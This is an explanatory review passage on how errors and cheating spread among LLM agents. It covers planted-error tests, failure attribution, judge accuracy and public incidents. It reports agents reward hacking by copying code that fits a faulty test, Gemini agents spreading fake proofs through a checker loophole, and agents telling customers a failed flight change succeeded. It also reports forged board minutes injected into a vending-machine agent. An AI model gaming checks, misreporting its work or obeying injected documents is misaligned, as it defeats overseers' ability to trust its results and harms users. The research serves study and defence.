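A related method is used to look for the agent that caused a failure. When a whole chain of agents produces poor work, the agent with the worst output may only have received bad material. The method therefore takes the decline in each agent's work and subtracts the part that earlier agents' declines would explain. The agent with the largest remaining decline is treated as the cause.

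To test their method, Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent by telling it to return only a placeholder. The method found the fault in 77% of cases, while comparing each agent's work with a healthy run found it in 43%. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%.

In a follow-up, the researchers disabled agents in various positions and let each method choose one agent to get its original instructions back. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy group. But a placeholder is an obvious fault, and the method checks only whether an agent produced any real content. An agent that reported the $45 textbook price would count as healthy, so these results don't show that the method can trace a silent error.

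### One faulty agent in different structures

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent unreliable in each of six existing multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default in 20% of the lines. The systems worked on code, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging texts.

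| Structure | Example | Faulty agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Two debaters and a judge | A debater | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Two agents that take turns | The one doing the work | 10.5 points |
| Linear | An analyst, a coder and a tester | The coder | 23.7 points |

The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. (The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems, perhaps because it measures them relative to the starting scores.)

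Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's benefit to its top agent, which always sees several versions of the answer. The linear example has only one coder, so no agent has a second version to compare. The benefit may therefore come from having two attempts at the same work, regardless of the structure.

The main tests also did not make the judge faulty. In two of the other systems, errors by the agent that gives orders did more damage than errors by the agent that carries them out. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, scored 22.0 on code with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

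The systems also differed in their prompts and number of agents. Two of them, both non-hierarchical, ran only the coding task, where errors did the most damage. This may have made hierarchies look safer than they are, depending on how the researchers weighted the averages.

Planted errors sometimes improved the result. In one run, an agent spotted a planted bug and asked for a correction, and the coder fixed an older bug as well. But in another case, wrong code passed review because of a comment beside it saying the bug was already fixed.

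Two defences worked well on code. One told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In the linear example, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two defences together raised it to 75.0. Code is well suited to inspection, though, because many bugs are visible in the code itself.

A hierarchy can also help an error spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors cascade among agents. Its fitted rate of spread was 0.67 in groups with a central agent and 0.37 in decentralised ones, though the error eventually reached almost the whole group in both (100% and 98%). A central agent protects the others if it checks what it receives, but it can pass any error it accepts to all of them.

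Long chains don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), agents refined one another's answers in sequence. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

### Does structure matter more than the model?

AgentChaos is a tool that damages the replies an agent system receives from its language model. Its developers make the boldest claim, that the system's structure determines its robustness and the model's ability does not. The table shows the average loss on a set of programming problems, in percentage points.

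| Model | MapCoder (sequence) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (evolutionary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed 1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder did far worse than the other systems with every model, and switching models never changed a system's loss by more than 6.5 points. The developers also claim that the systems rank the same with all four models, but in their own figures EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and came third with each of the other models.

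Most of the tool's 65 faults are also timeouts, error codes, and empty, cut-off or garbled replies. Even an excellent model can't use a reply it never received, so the model can do little to affect the result of such a test. A plausible false statement tests the model's judgment better.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of fault, including false statements, and concluded that the group's structure and the model matter about equally. When they planted false facts in MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 still solved 45% of the tasks it could normally solve, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 23%.

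A different fault reversed the order. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, one agent drafts an answer and a judge sends bad drafts back for revision. The researchers told the judge to trust every draft, then put errors in the drafts. GPT-5 kept only 6% of its normal successes, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 71%, largely because it disobeyed the instruction. This 64-point gap arose between models working in the same structure. It is weak evidence about GPT-5's ability to spot errors, since the judge had been told not to look for them.

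Jia and colleagues ran each system on a different task: writing code, answering questions about tables, or shopping online. Faulty plans cut MetaGPT's score to as little as 44%, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89%, but the difference could come from the tasks as well as the systems' structures.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing agents on the same tasks with the same tools and computing budget, but planted no errors. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.35 on average and a group with a central coordinator scored 0.63. On a planning game, the average fell from 0.57 for the single agent to 0.28 for the group. The financial work split easily into parallel searches, whereas the game needed a few steps in a fixed order.

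The same study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate extra work from the length of the agents' records rather than counting extra wrong answers. Failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that the analysis doesn't separate the effects of task size from those of group structure.

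Structure mattered in all of these studies, but whether it mattered more than the model depended on the fault and the task. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the number of agents that read the error mattered at least as much as the structure or the model.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy one another's behavior as well as their claims. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It used 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

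Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

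In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The rows below come from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they aren't a single controlled comparison.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
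| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty, so no earlier cheat had prompted them. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence.

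The models differed greatly in how often they cheated. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of all the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the details may not hold for other models.

Agents could copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Changing only the label on the code changed how many agents copied it, which points to permission. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that a working method was useful to them even without approval.

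Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked accepted. The same kind of warning in the record beside the code had almost no effect.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

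On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the planted cheater was still there. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the problem, which may partly explain the gap between 44% and 2%. The experiments that changed one label at a time are stronger evidence of cause and effect.

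Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints.

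### Why a test for false facts misses copied cheating

Suppose the school's buyer finds the correct total of $2,604, then reads in a log of earlier orders that another buyer once split a large order in two to stay under the $2,000 limit. The system approved both halves, so the school's buyer also places two orders, each for 20 books. With delivery, each order comes to 20 × $62 × 1.05 = $1,302. Every figure is correct, but the head teacher never sees the order.

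This buyer would pass a test that plants a false price, because the test checks whether the agent used the right price. Looking up the publisher's page wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the log contains no false statement. Similarly, the copied code in Vaid's experiments did pass the visible tests, so a tester who measured success by those tests would record the cheating as an improvement.

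Testers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and look only for misconduct. Their test would then pass a buyer that believes the outdated $45 price and sends a total of $1,890 for approval, because the buyer has broken no rule. To catch both errors and misconduct, a tester has to check the agent's answer against the truth and its actions against its instructions.

Errors and cheating can also last for different lengths of time. A false price for a chemistry book matters little when the next order is for history books, but a trick for avoiding approval works for both. Vaid tested whether cheating carries over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent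 took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation.

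## Records of failures in agent runs and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the error and where to put it. Records of ordinary runs show which errors arise without interference. These records are harder to interpret because there is no matching run without the error, and many collections contain only failed runs.

### Sorting failures into types

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. With six expert annotators, they identified 14 failure modes in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result.

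To test whether people could apply the list consistently, annotators labelled 15 records independently. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model then labelled all 1,642 records. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most records, so two labellers will often agree on "absent" by chance. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%.

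About 32% of the failures fell into the category for misalignment between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, gives the breakdown:

| Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
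| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | under 1% |

In the largest of the category's six failure modes, a single agent decides one thing and does another. Without that mode, the category shrinks from 32% to about 19%. More importantly for the textbook purchase, none of the six modes covers an agent believing a wrong message. A labeller would probably record the $45 price as a verification failure, if at all. The 32% therefore does not measure how often one agent's error misleads another.

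### Failures in runs that succeeded

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares failed runs with successful ones. Counting failure modes in failed runs alone doesn't show which of them caused the failures, because the same faults may also be common in successful runs. The table shows how often runs included incorrect verification, where an agent checks a wrong output and approves it.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
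|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This mode separated failures from successes better than any other, yet it also appeared in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs. What it reveals about a single run depends on how often the system fails. If half of Gemini's runs fail, a run with incorrect verification has an 83% chance of being a failure:

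0.66 × 0.5 / (0.66 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5) ≈ 83%

If only one run in ten fails, the chance drops to about 34%. A labeller who knows that a run failed may also judge its checks more harshly.

Other recent studies lack this comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its classification only on incorrect runs, which it lists as a limitation. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, also labelled only failures, but it found that agents don't always accept what they are told. In failed runs on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the agent often ignored its adviser's input when the decision to consult came from outside the agent.

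### Which agent, and which step?

To repair a system, a developer needs to know where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

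The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned failure into success. An example from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, shows why it can be hard to find. The task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings:

1. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table with one of the rankings, which was correct.
2. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings. It left out the film in tenth place, *Demon Slayer*, and included the one just below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*.
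3. At step 19, the system reported five shared films. The right answer was six.

The wrong number first appears as an answer at step 19, but the decisive error is at step 16. Someone who saw only the final answer might blame the web search, even though it returned the right table. Records like this one help readers tell whether a dependency was bad or the agent misread a good one.

By definition, confirming that an error is decisive requires correcting the step, continuing the run and seeing whether it succeeds. The experts who labeled Who&When didn't do this. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that both their labels and the language models' answers came from reading the logs. Each label is therefore an expert's judgment about what would have happened if the step had been corrected.

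Some failures also have more than one reasonable label. The order would have gone to the head teacher if the buyer had found the right textbook price, or if the approver had looked up the price itself. Under the definition, the label goes to the buyer because it acted first. But the school can't correct the shop's website and might find it easier to give the approver a search tool. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a benchmark with one accepted answer per failure makes models look worse than they are. In its experiments, models sampled several times found several attributions that made sense from different perspectives.

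The labels also cannot record a faulty document as the cause of a failure. Each label identifies an agent and a step, so a failure caused by an outdated page is attributed to the agent that fetched or used it.

### How accurate attribution is in 2026

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best results were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step. Results have improved a lot since then:

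| Records and method | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading the whole record | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The CoLFA figures and the figure for Sonnet reading the whole record come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The method works backwards from the final answer, looking for handoffs and for distinctive numbers or phrases that recur between steps. It then gives the model a detailed record of the connected steps and only an outline of the rest. DeFA also links steps, but it uses a model to identify which steps used earlier results and to trace how a suspected error affected later steps.

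Both methods helped far more to identify the exact step than to identify the agent. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 found the exact step 17.9% of the time when it read the whole record and 52.7% of the time with DeFA. The gap was much smaller for getting within three steps, at 68.5% without DeFA and 71.7% with it. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway would therefore gain much less from DeFA than one who needs the exact step.

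Long records are still difficult. The 1,140 failed runs in the LongRCA benchmark average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in fewer than a quarter of them, and its guesses were off by about 35 steps on average. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, so length may not be the only reason for the lower score on LongRCA. A company investigating a real failure often won't have the correct answer.

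### Planted errors are easier to find

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids having to judge causes from logs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They know which step caused each failure because they planted the error.

Attribution methods do much better on these records. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7% on Who&When. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a wider gap in *RecordRoute*. Their method learns from labelled failures to rank the steps in a record by their wording. It found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant, a set of 218 failed runs.

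Part of this gap is due to length. The planted records have about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27, so random guessing finds roughly 31% of the planted errors and 9% of the natural ones. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to perfection the method covers. The benchmark's official score, which gives each agent framework equal weight, was 88.5% for RecordRoute:

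planted: (88.5 − 31.1) / (100 − 31.1) ≈ 83%

natural: (27.1 − 8.7) / (100 − 8.7) ≈ 20%

So the planted errors were easier to find even after allowing for chance, perhaps because they look different from the surrounding text. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and removed the task, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the planted errors. It is hard to tell whether a price is wrong without the content words, so RecordRoute was probably relying on the form of the text.

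That skill carried over poorly to agent frameworks that RecordRoute wasn't trained on. It found 49.0% of the errors there, while always choosing the last step found 49.4%. RecordRoute's result looks better, at 55.0%, when every framework is given equal weight. The benchmark files also contained more direct clues. For *BLADE* (2026), researchers had to remove background data that gave away where the errors had been planted.

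The same caution applies to REPA's success in finding a disabled agent.

Failure attributions can be useful even when some are wrong. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes advice for agents based on past runs, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method. This experiment tests whether the diagnoses help, which is closer to what developers want to know than whether they match an expert's labels.

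### Estimating the risk an agent inherits

Researchers can also use records to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong before anyone has checked them. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates each agent's risk of error from its own output and the messages it received.

Earlier methods assumed that a riskier sender can never make the receiver safer. But a receiver may notice a bad message and correct it, or spoil a good one. Ganguly and colleagues therefore trained a model to read each exchange and produce two numbers, one for the effect on the receiver if the sender was right (d₀) and one for the effect if the sender was wrong (d₁). Positive numbers raise the receiver's risk. The method weights the two by the sender's own estimated risk, r:

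receiver's score = b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

where b is the score based on the receiver alone. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means a 50% risk.

Suppose the approver's own score is −1, which is a risk of 27%. (These numbers are invented.) The approver has copied the buyer's total, so the exchange gets d₀ = −0.5 and d₁ = 2. If the buyer's risk is 30%, the approver's score becomes

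−1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.75

or a risk of 32%. If the buyer's risk is 90%, the approver's risk rises to 68%. In a longer chain, the approver's figure would then feed into the next agent's.

The researchers tested the method on groups of four agents answering maths, medical and general questions. They used AUROC to measure how well it separated right from wrong final answers. AUROC is the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, AUROC was about 0.05 higher when the method read the exchanges between agents than when it read only the last agent's text.

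When the agents worked in sequence, tracking risk along the whole chain instead of only from the previous agent raised the average slightly, from 0.631 to 0.655. This is still a weak signal, because a right answer would look riskier than a wrong one about a third of the time.

The method did better at spotting receivers that spoiled a correct message. On medical questions where the sender was right, it scored 0.68 with the smallest model and 0.88 with the largest. All three models came from the Qwen3 family, and the largest had only 4 billion parameters. With the largest model, an older method sometimes did better overall. The estimate also requires the receiver's finished output, so it can be used to flag an answer for review but not to warn the receiver beforehand. It reflects patterns in the records that may not be causal. For example, an exchange may look risky because the question was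 hard for both agents.

### A satirical article in Google's answers

Benchmark records come from tasks that researchers selected. Public incidents show what happened when ordinary users, journalists and pranksters supplied the inputs.

Google's AI Overviews summarise web pages above the search results. In May 2024, people who asked how many rocks they should eat got the answer that geologists recommended at least one small rock a day. The source was a satirical article from The Onion. A company that makes software for geologists and engineers had republished it on its website, where it was less obviously a joke.

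The wrong input was a real page, copied to a place that made it more believable. The search system selected it, and the model summarised it accurately. Recognising the article as satire could have stopped the error, as could checking it against the model's own knowledge that people shouldn't eat rocks. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged the case in a company blog post that month and explained that hardly any serious pages discuss the question, so the search had little else to find. Google then limited the use of satire and user posts in these answers.

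The frequency of such errors is disputed. Users shared many strange answers, but Reid said that some of the screenshots were fake and that others came from unusual searches. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Most incident reports give no such rate, but this one covers only policy violations, and an answer can be false without breaking a content policy.

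The hot-dog post described earlier was similar, but the journalist wrote it to see what would happen, so it was a planted-error test on a public system. Claude resisted it, which allows a comparison between products but is not a paired run.

### Forged minutes for a vending machine

In late 2025, an agent based on Claude was deceived while running a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, in an experiment set up by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs. The agent ordered stock, set prices and chatted with staff, who quickly persuaded it to give things away. In a second version, another agent acted as its chief executive and was supposed to keep it under control.

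The newspaper's account, by Joanna Stern, allows the error to be followed from one agent to the next:

- **The wrong input:** a reporter gave the shopkeeping agent a document saying that the business existed partly for the enjoyment of the newspaper's staff. With it came forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit.
- **The step that accepted it:** the shopkeeper passed the news to the chief executive. After some discussion between the two agents, the chief executive accepted the board's decision.
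- **The missed check:** neither agent confirmed the decision with the people who had set up the business.
- **The outcome:** everything in the machine became free.

The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt, but the forged minutes did not cause all of it, since staff had already obtained free goods by other means. How much the minutes added is unknown because there was no second machine, run without the document, for comparison. Journalists trying to break the system are also not typical customers.

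The case combines wrong information with an injected instruction. The minutes misstated what the board had decided, and believing them meant following the board's supposed order. An agent trained to ignore commands inside documents could still be deceived, because a chief executive should act on a genuine board decision.

The incident also combined several weaknesses that the experiments mostly tested separately. The document looked official, the first agent passed it on, and the supervisor that should have caught the error depended on the shopkeeper for evidence. The forged minutes also removed the supervisor's authority to object. A tester who planted only wrong prices would probably not have thought of that.

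## What a planted-error test can and cannot prove

Records of real failures are seldom enough to determine what caused them. Running the same task with and without a planted error can show that the error changed the outcome, but not that the agent used poor judgment. To show poor judgment, a tester also has to know what the agent could see when it relied on the error.

### A flight change that never happened

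*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with simulated shop and airline customers. In one test, a customer asks an agent to change a flight reservation. The agent requests the change and the tool returns "status: success", but the researchers' software has blocked the update. If the agent looks up the reservation, it finds the old flight.

Two runs can then contain the same false statement:

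- One agent tells the customer that the change went through, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight.
- Another agent looks up the reservation first, finds the old flight, and still tells the customer that the change went through.

A test that records only the false statement can't distinguish the two agents' errors. The agent that spoke first trusted a success message, and its only fault was not checking. The other agent contradicted evidence already in its input.

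Across five models, 101 of 141 runs adopted this error:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the result of the change | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The overall adoption rate is 72%, but only 30% of the agents that saw the evidence in time then contradicted it. At least 13 of those 17 runs came from one model, deepseek-flash, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

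The other 84 runs support a different criticism, that the agents could have checked and didn't. He and colleagues used only cases in which an ordinary lookup could reveal the truth before the agent needed it. Whether the agents should have checked depends on how often success messages are false and how much time or money a lookup takes.

GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the error every time. A ranking by adoption rate would mostly reflect which models checked, and we could learn almost nothing from it about how DeepSeek V4 Pro handles contradictory evidence.

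Small details of the test also affected whether agents checked. In a comparison using four of the models, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation again. The number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs (66%) to all 115, even though the models and the fault were the same.

### What counts as counterevidence

He and colleagues set five conditions for valid counterevidence. In the textbook example, they would work like this:

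- **Authority:** the source is at least as authoritative on the point as the source of the error. The publisher's page meets this condition for the publisher's own book.
- **Entity:** it concerns the same thing, so the price of a different book doesn't count.
- **Scope:** it concerns the same state or request. Last year's invoice fails this condition, as does a reservation record that the agent read before it asked for the change.
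- **Independence:** the tester's software has not altered it to agree with the error.
- **Sufficiency:** together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the error.

It is easy to misjudge whether an agent has seen enough evidence to detect a planted error. In another *SSCBench* fault, the software changes an option of an item in a customer's order, such as its colour. The product record lists the variants on sale, but the agent can use it to detect the false colour only once it knows which variant the customer ordered. A tester who counted every relevant lookup as counterevidence would wrongly conclude that some agents had ignored proof they didn't have.

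In two of the faults, the tool output that contained the error also contained evidence against it. In one, the software moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight, and agents adopted that date in all 149 runs. In the other, the output gave the wrong payment type next to a payment identifier that contradicted it, and agents adopted the error in 89 of 150 runs. These results are better evidence than the flight change that agents overlook contradictions in their input, although a date is easier to overlook than the result of a deliberate lookup.

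Counterevidence helped when agents looked for it. In another paired check of the flight change, agents adopted the error in 47 of 56 runs when the reservation record contradicted the false success message, and in all 56 when the researchers made the record agree with it.

### The first mistake and the final position

An agent can make a false statement and correct it later. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after using the false result, and in 26 of them it no longer endorsed the error at the end. In another 17 runs, the agent saw the evidence first but adopted the error anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the error at the end.

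Forty of the 57 agents that had the evidence early avoided the error altogether. The group of 17 contains only the agents that failed, so it doesn't show that early evidence does harm. Agents that saw the counterevidence late didn't always correct the error. With the false product option, 20 of 32 still endorsed it at the end.

A test that grades only the final position would count those 26 corrected runs as successes. That may be fair for a customer who gets a correction a minute later, but it would be wrong for a school that has already placed its order. A tester has to check the order itself before claiming that an agent repaired its mistake.

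### How automated judges get it wrong

Reading hundreds of agent records takes a long time, so many testers use another language model as a judge. To test such judges, He and colleagues had three people review 120 runs with planted errors, and a fourth settle their disagreements. The reviewers found that the agent had adopted the planted error in 88 runs. The table compares four automated methods with the reviewers' verdicts. The false-alarm figures exclude runs on which a method gave no verdict.

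| Method | Adoption score (F1) | Found the exact first faulty step | False alarms, agent resisted the error | False alarms, no planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the record | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 |
| Same, with a description of the fault | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 |
| AgentRx, a diagnosis tool, with a description of the fault | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
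| Rules learned from clean databases | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

F1 combines the share of flagged runs that really adopted the error with the share of adopting runs that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. A score of 0.82 sounds good, but a judge that answered "adopted" for every run would score slightly higher:

2 × 88 / (2 × 88 + 32) ≈ 0.85

The methods usually distinguished a run with a planted error from a clean run. They were much worse at distinguishing an agent that believed the error from one that resisted it, which is what the tester wants to know.

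AgentRx also found 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence had arrived in time, but only 9% when it never appeared. If the agent never does a lookup, nothing in the record contradicts the success message. A tester who relied on AgentRx would miss most of the agents that never checked, the largest group of failures in the flight test.

The counts in *SSCBench* don't depend on these judges. The study's own labelling procedure, built around each specific fault, agreed with the human verdict on adoption in 111 of 120 runs.

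Judges can also mistake a warning for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The original judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts. On average, it flagged 29% of the facts when the agents worked without messages and 55% when they read everything their teammates wrote. Rodrigues had concluded that the wrong information was spreading from agent to agent.

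But the judge would also flag a planner that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Three new judges, from three companies, separated wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to another source. Under their scoring, sharing messages changed the rate of wrong statements by −2 percentage points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4). Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city.

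Rodrigues withdrew the claim that sharing messages had spread the error. The new labels come from language models too, and no person has checked them. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, the rate of wrong statements fell by 5 points when two judges had to agree and rose by 1.6 points when one was enough. So the large increase was mostly a scoring mistake, but sharing may still have had a small effect. The objection doesn't apply to experiments that compare a final answer with a known correct one, such as Gong and colleagues' handoff tests.

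Simple scoring rules can be less accurate than a judge. When Gurram's planted arguments raised the share of wrong answers by 22 points, scores from a program that looked for expected words fell by only 3 points on the same runs, because an answer about the wrong city still contained many of those words. The answer key can also be wrong. In 360 of 945 tasks, the stored sequence of supposedly correct tool calls contradicted the question.

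Judges are more reliable when they have less to interpret. Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs by behaviour, such as drifting from the task or inventing an answer, and the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.58. It was 0.91 when the same models compared final answers with the known correct ones. A judge's finding that an agent gave a wrong answer is therefore much more reliable than its account of how the agent went wrong.

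### Errors that never took effect

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four planted faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of runs, because each occurred only if the agent called a particular tool.

A poor agent can look robust in a planted-error test. In Gurram's test, the planted argument raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points. But the model called no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, and about 95% of its answers were wrong even without one.

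A planted error sometimes makes no difference. Kaynar and colleagues found false results in 38% of the runs meant to return partial data. The test applied the fault in 307 of those 324 runs, but in 84 of the 307 it changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row. If all the false results came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%. The finding that partial data misleads agents still holds, and the effect may be larger than the reported 38%.

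The test software can also introduce errors that nobody planned, so a run without planted errors is a sound baseline only if its tools work. During trial runs for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a simulated database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that tried to filter the records received all of them, with no sign that the filter had failed. The researchers found four such faults, invalidated six trial runs and discarded another 45.

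### Invented faults and unknown rates

Researchers invent most planted errors, so a high adoption rate doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects to make it more realistic. Explicit errors made up 71% of the mix, wrong content without an error message 19%, and late or missing replies 10%.

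These are shares of reported failures, not failure rates per tool call. Developers tend to report persistent faults that they can reproduce. Silent errors are probably under-reported too, since someone has to notice them first. The wrong content was still artificial, because the software replaced characters or words or changed a value's type, and a misspelled word is easier to spot than last year's price.

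*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) gives testers better examples to copy when they plant errors. It sorts 833 confirmed faults into 27 kinds. In one example, a server accepts a setting but never applies it. The 55 developers surveyed had met an average of 20 of the 27 kinds, but the survey does not show how many calls these faults affect.

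A planted-error test can show how the tested fault affects an agent, even without data on how often that fault occurs per call. A company that knows how often its own tools make that kind of error can use the result to estimate its risk.

Results from small test environments also may not hold in larger ones. ToxicBench's tables are tiny, so agents have little excuse for failing to check, but they might recover less often with a real database of a million rows.

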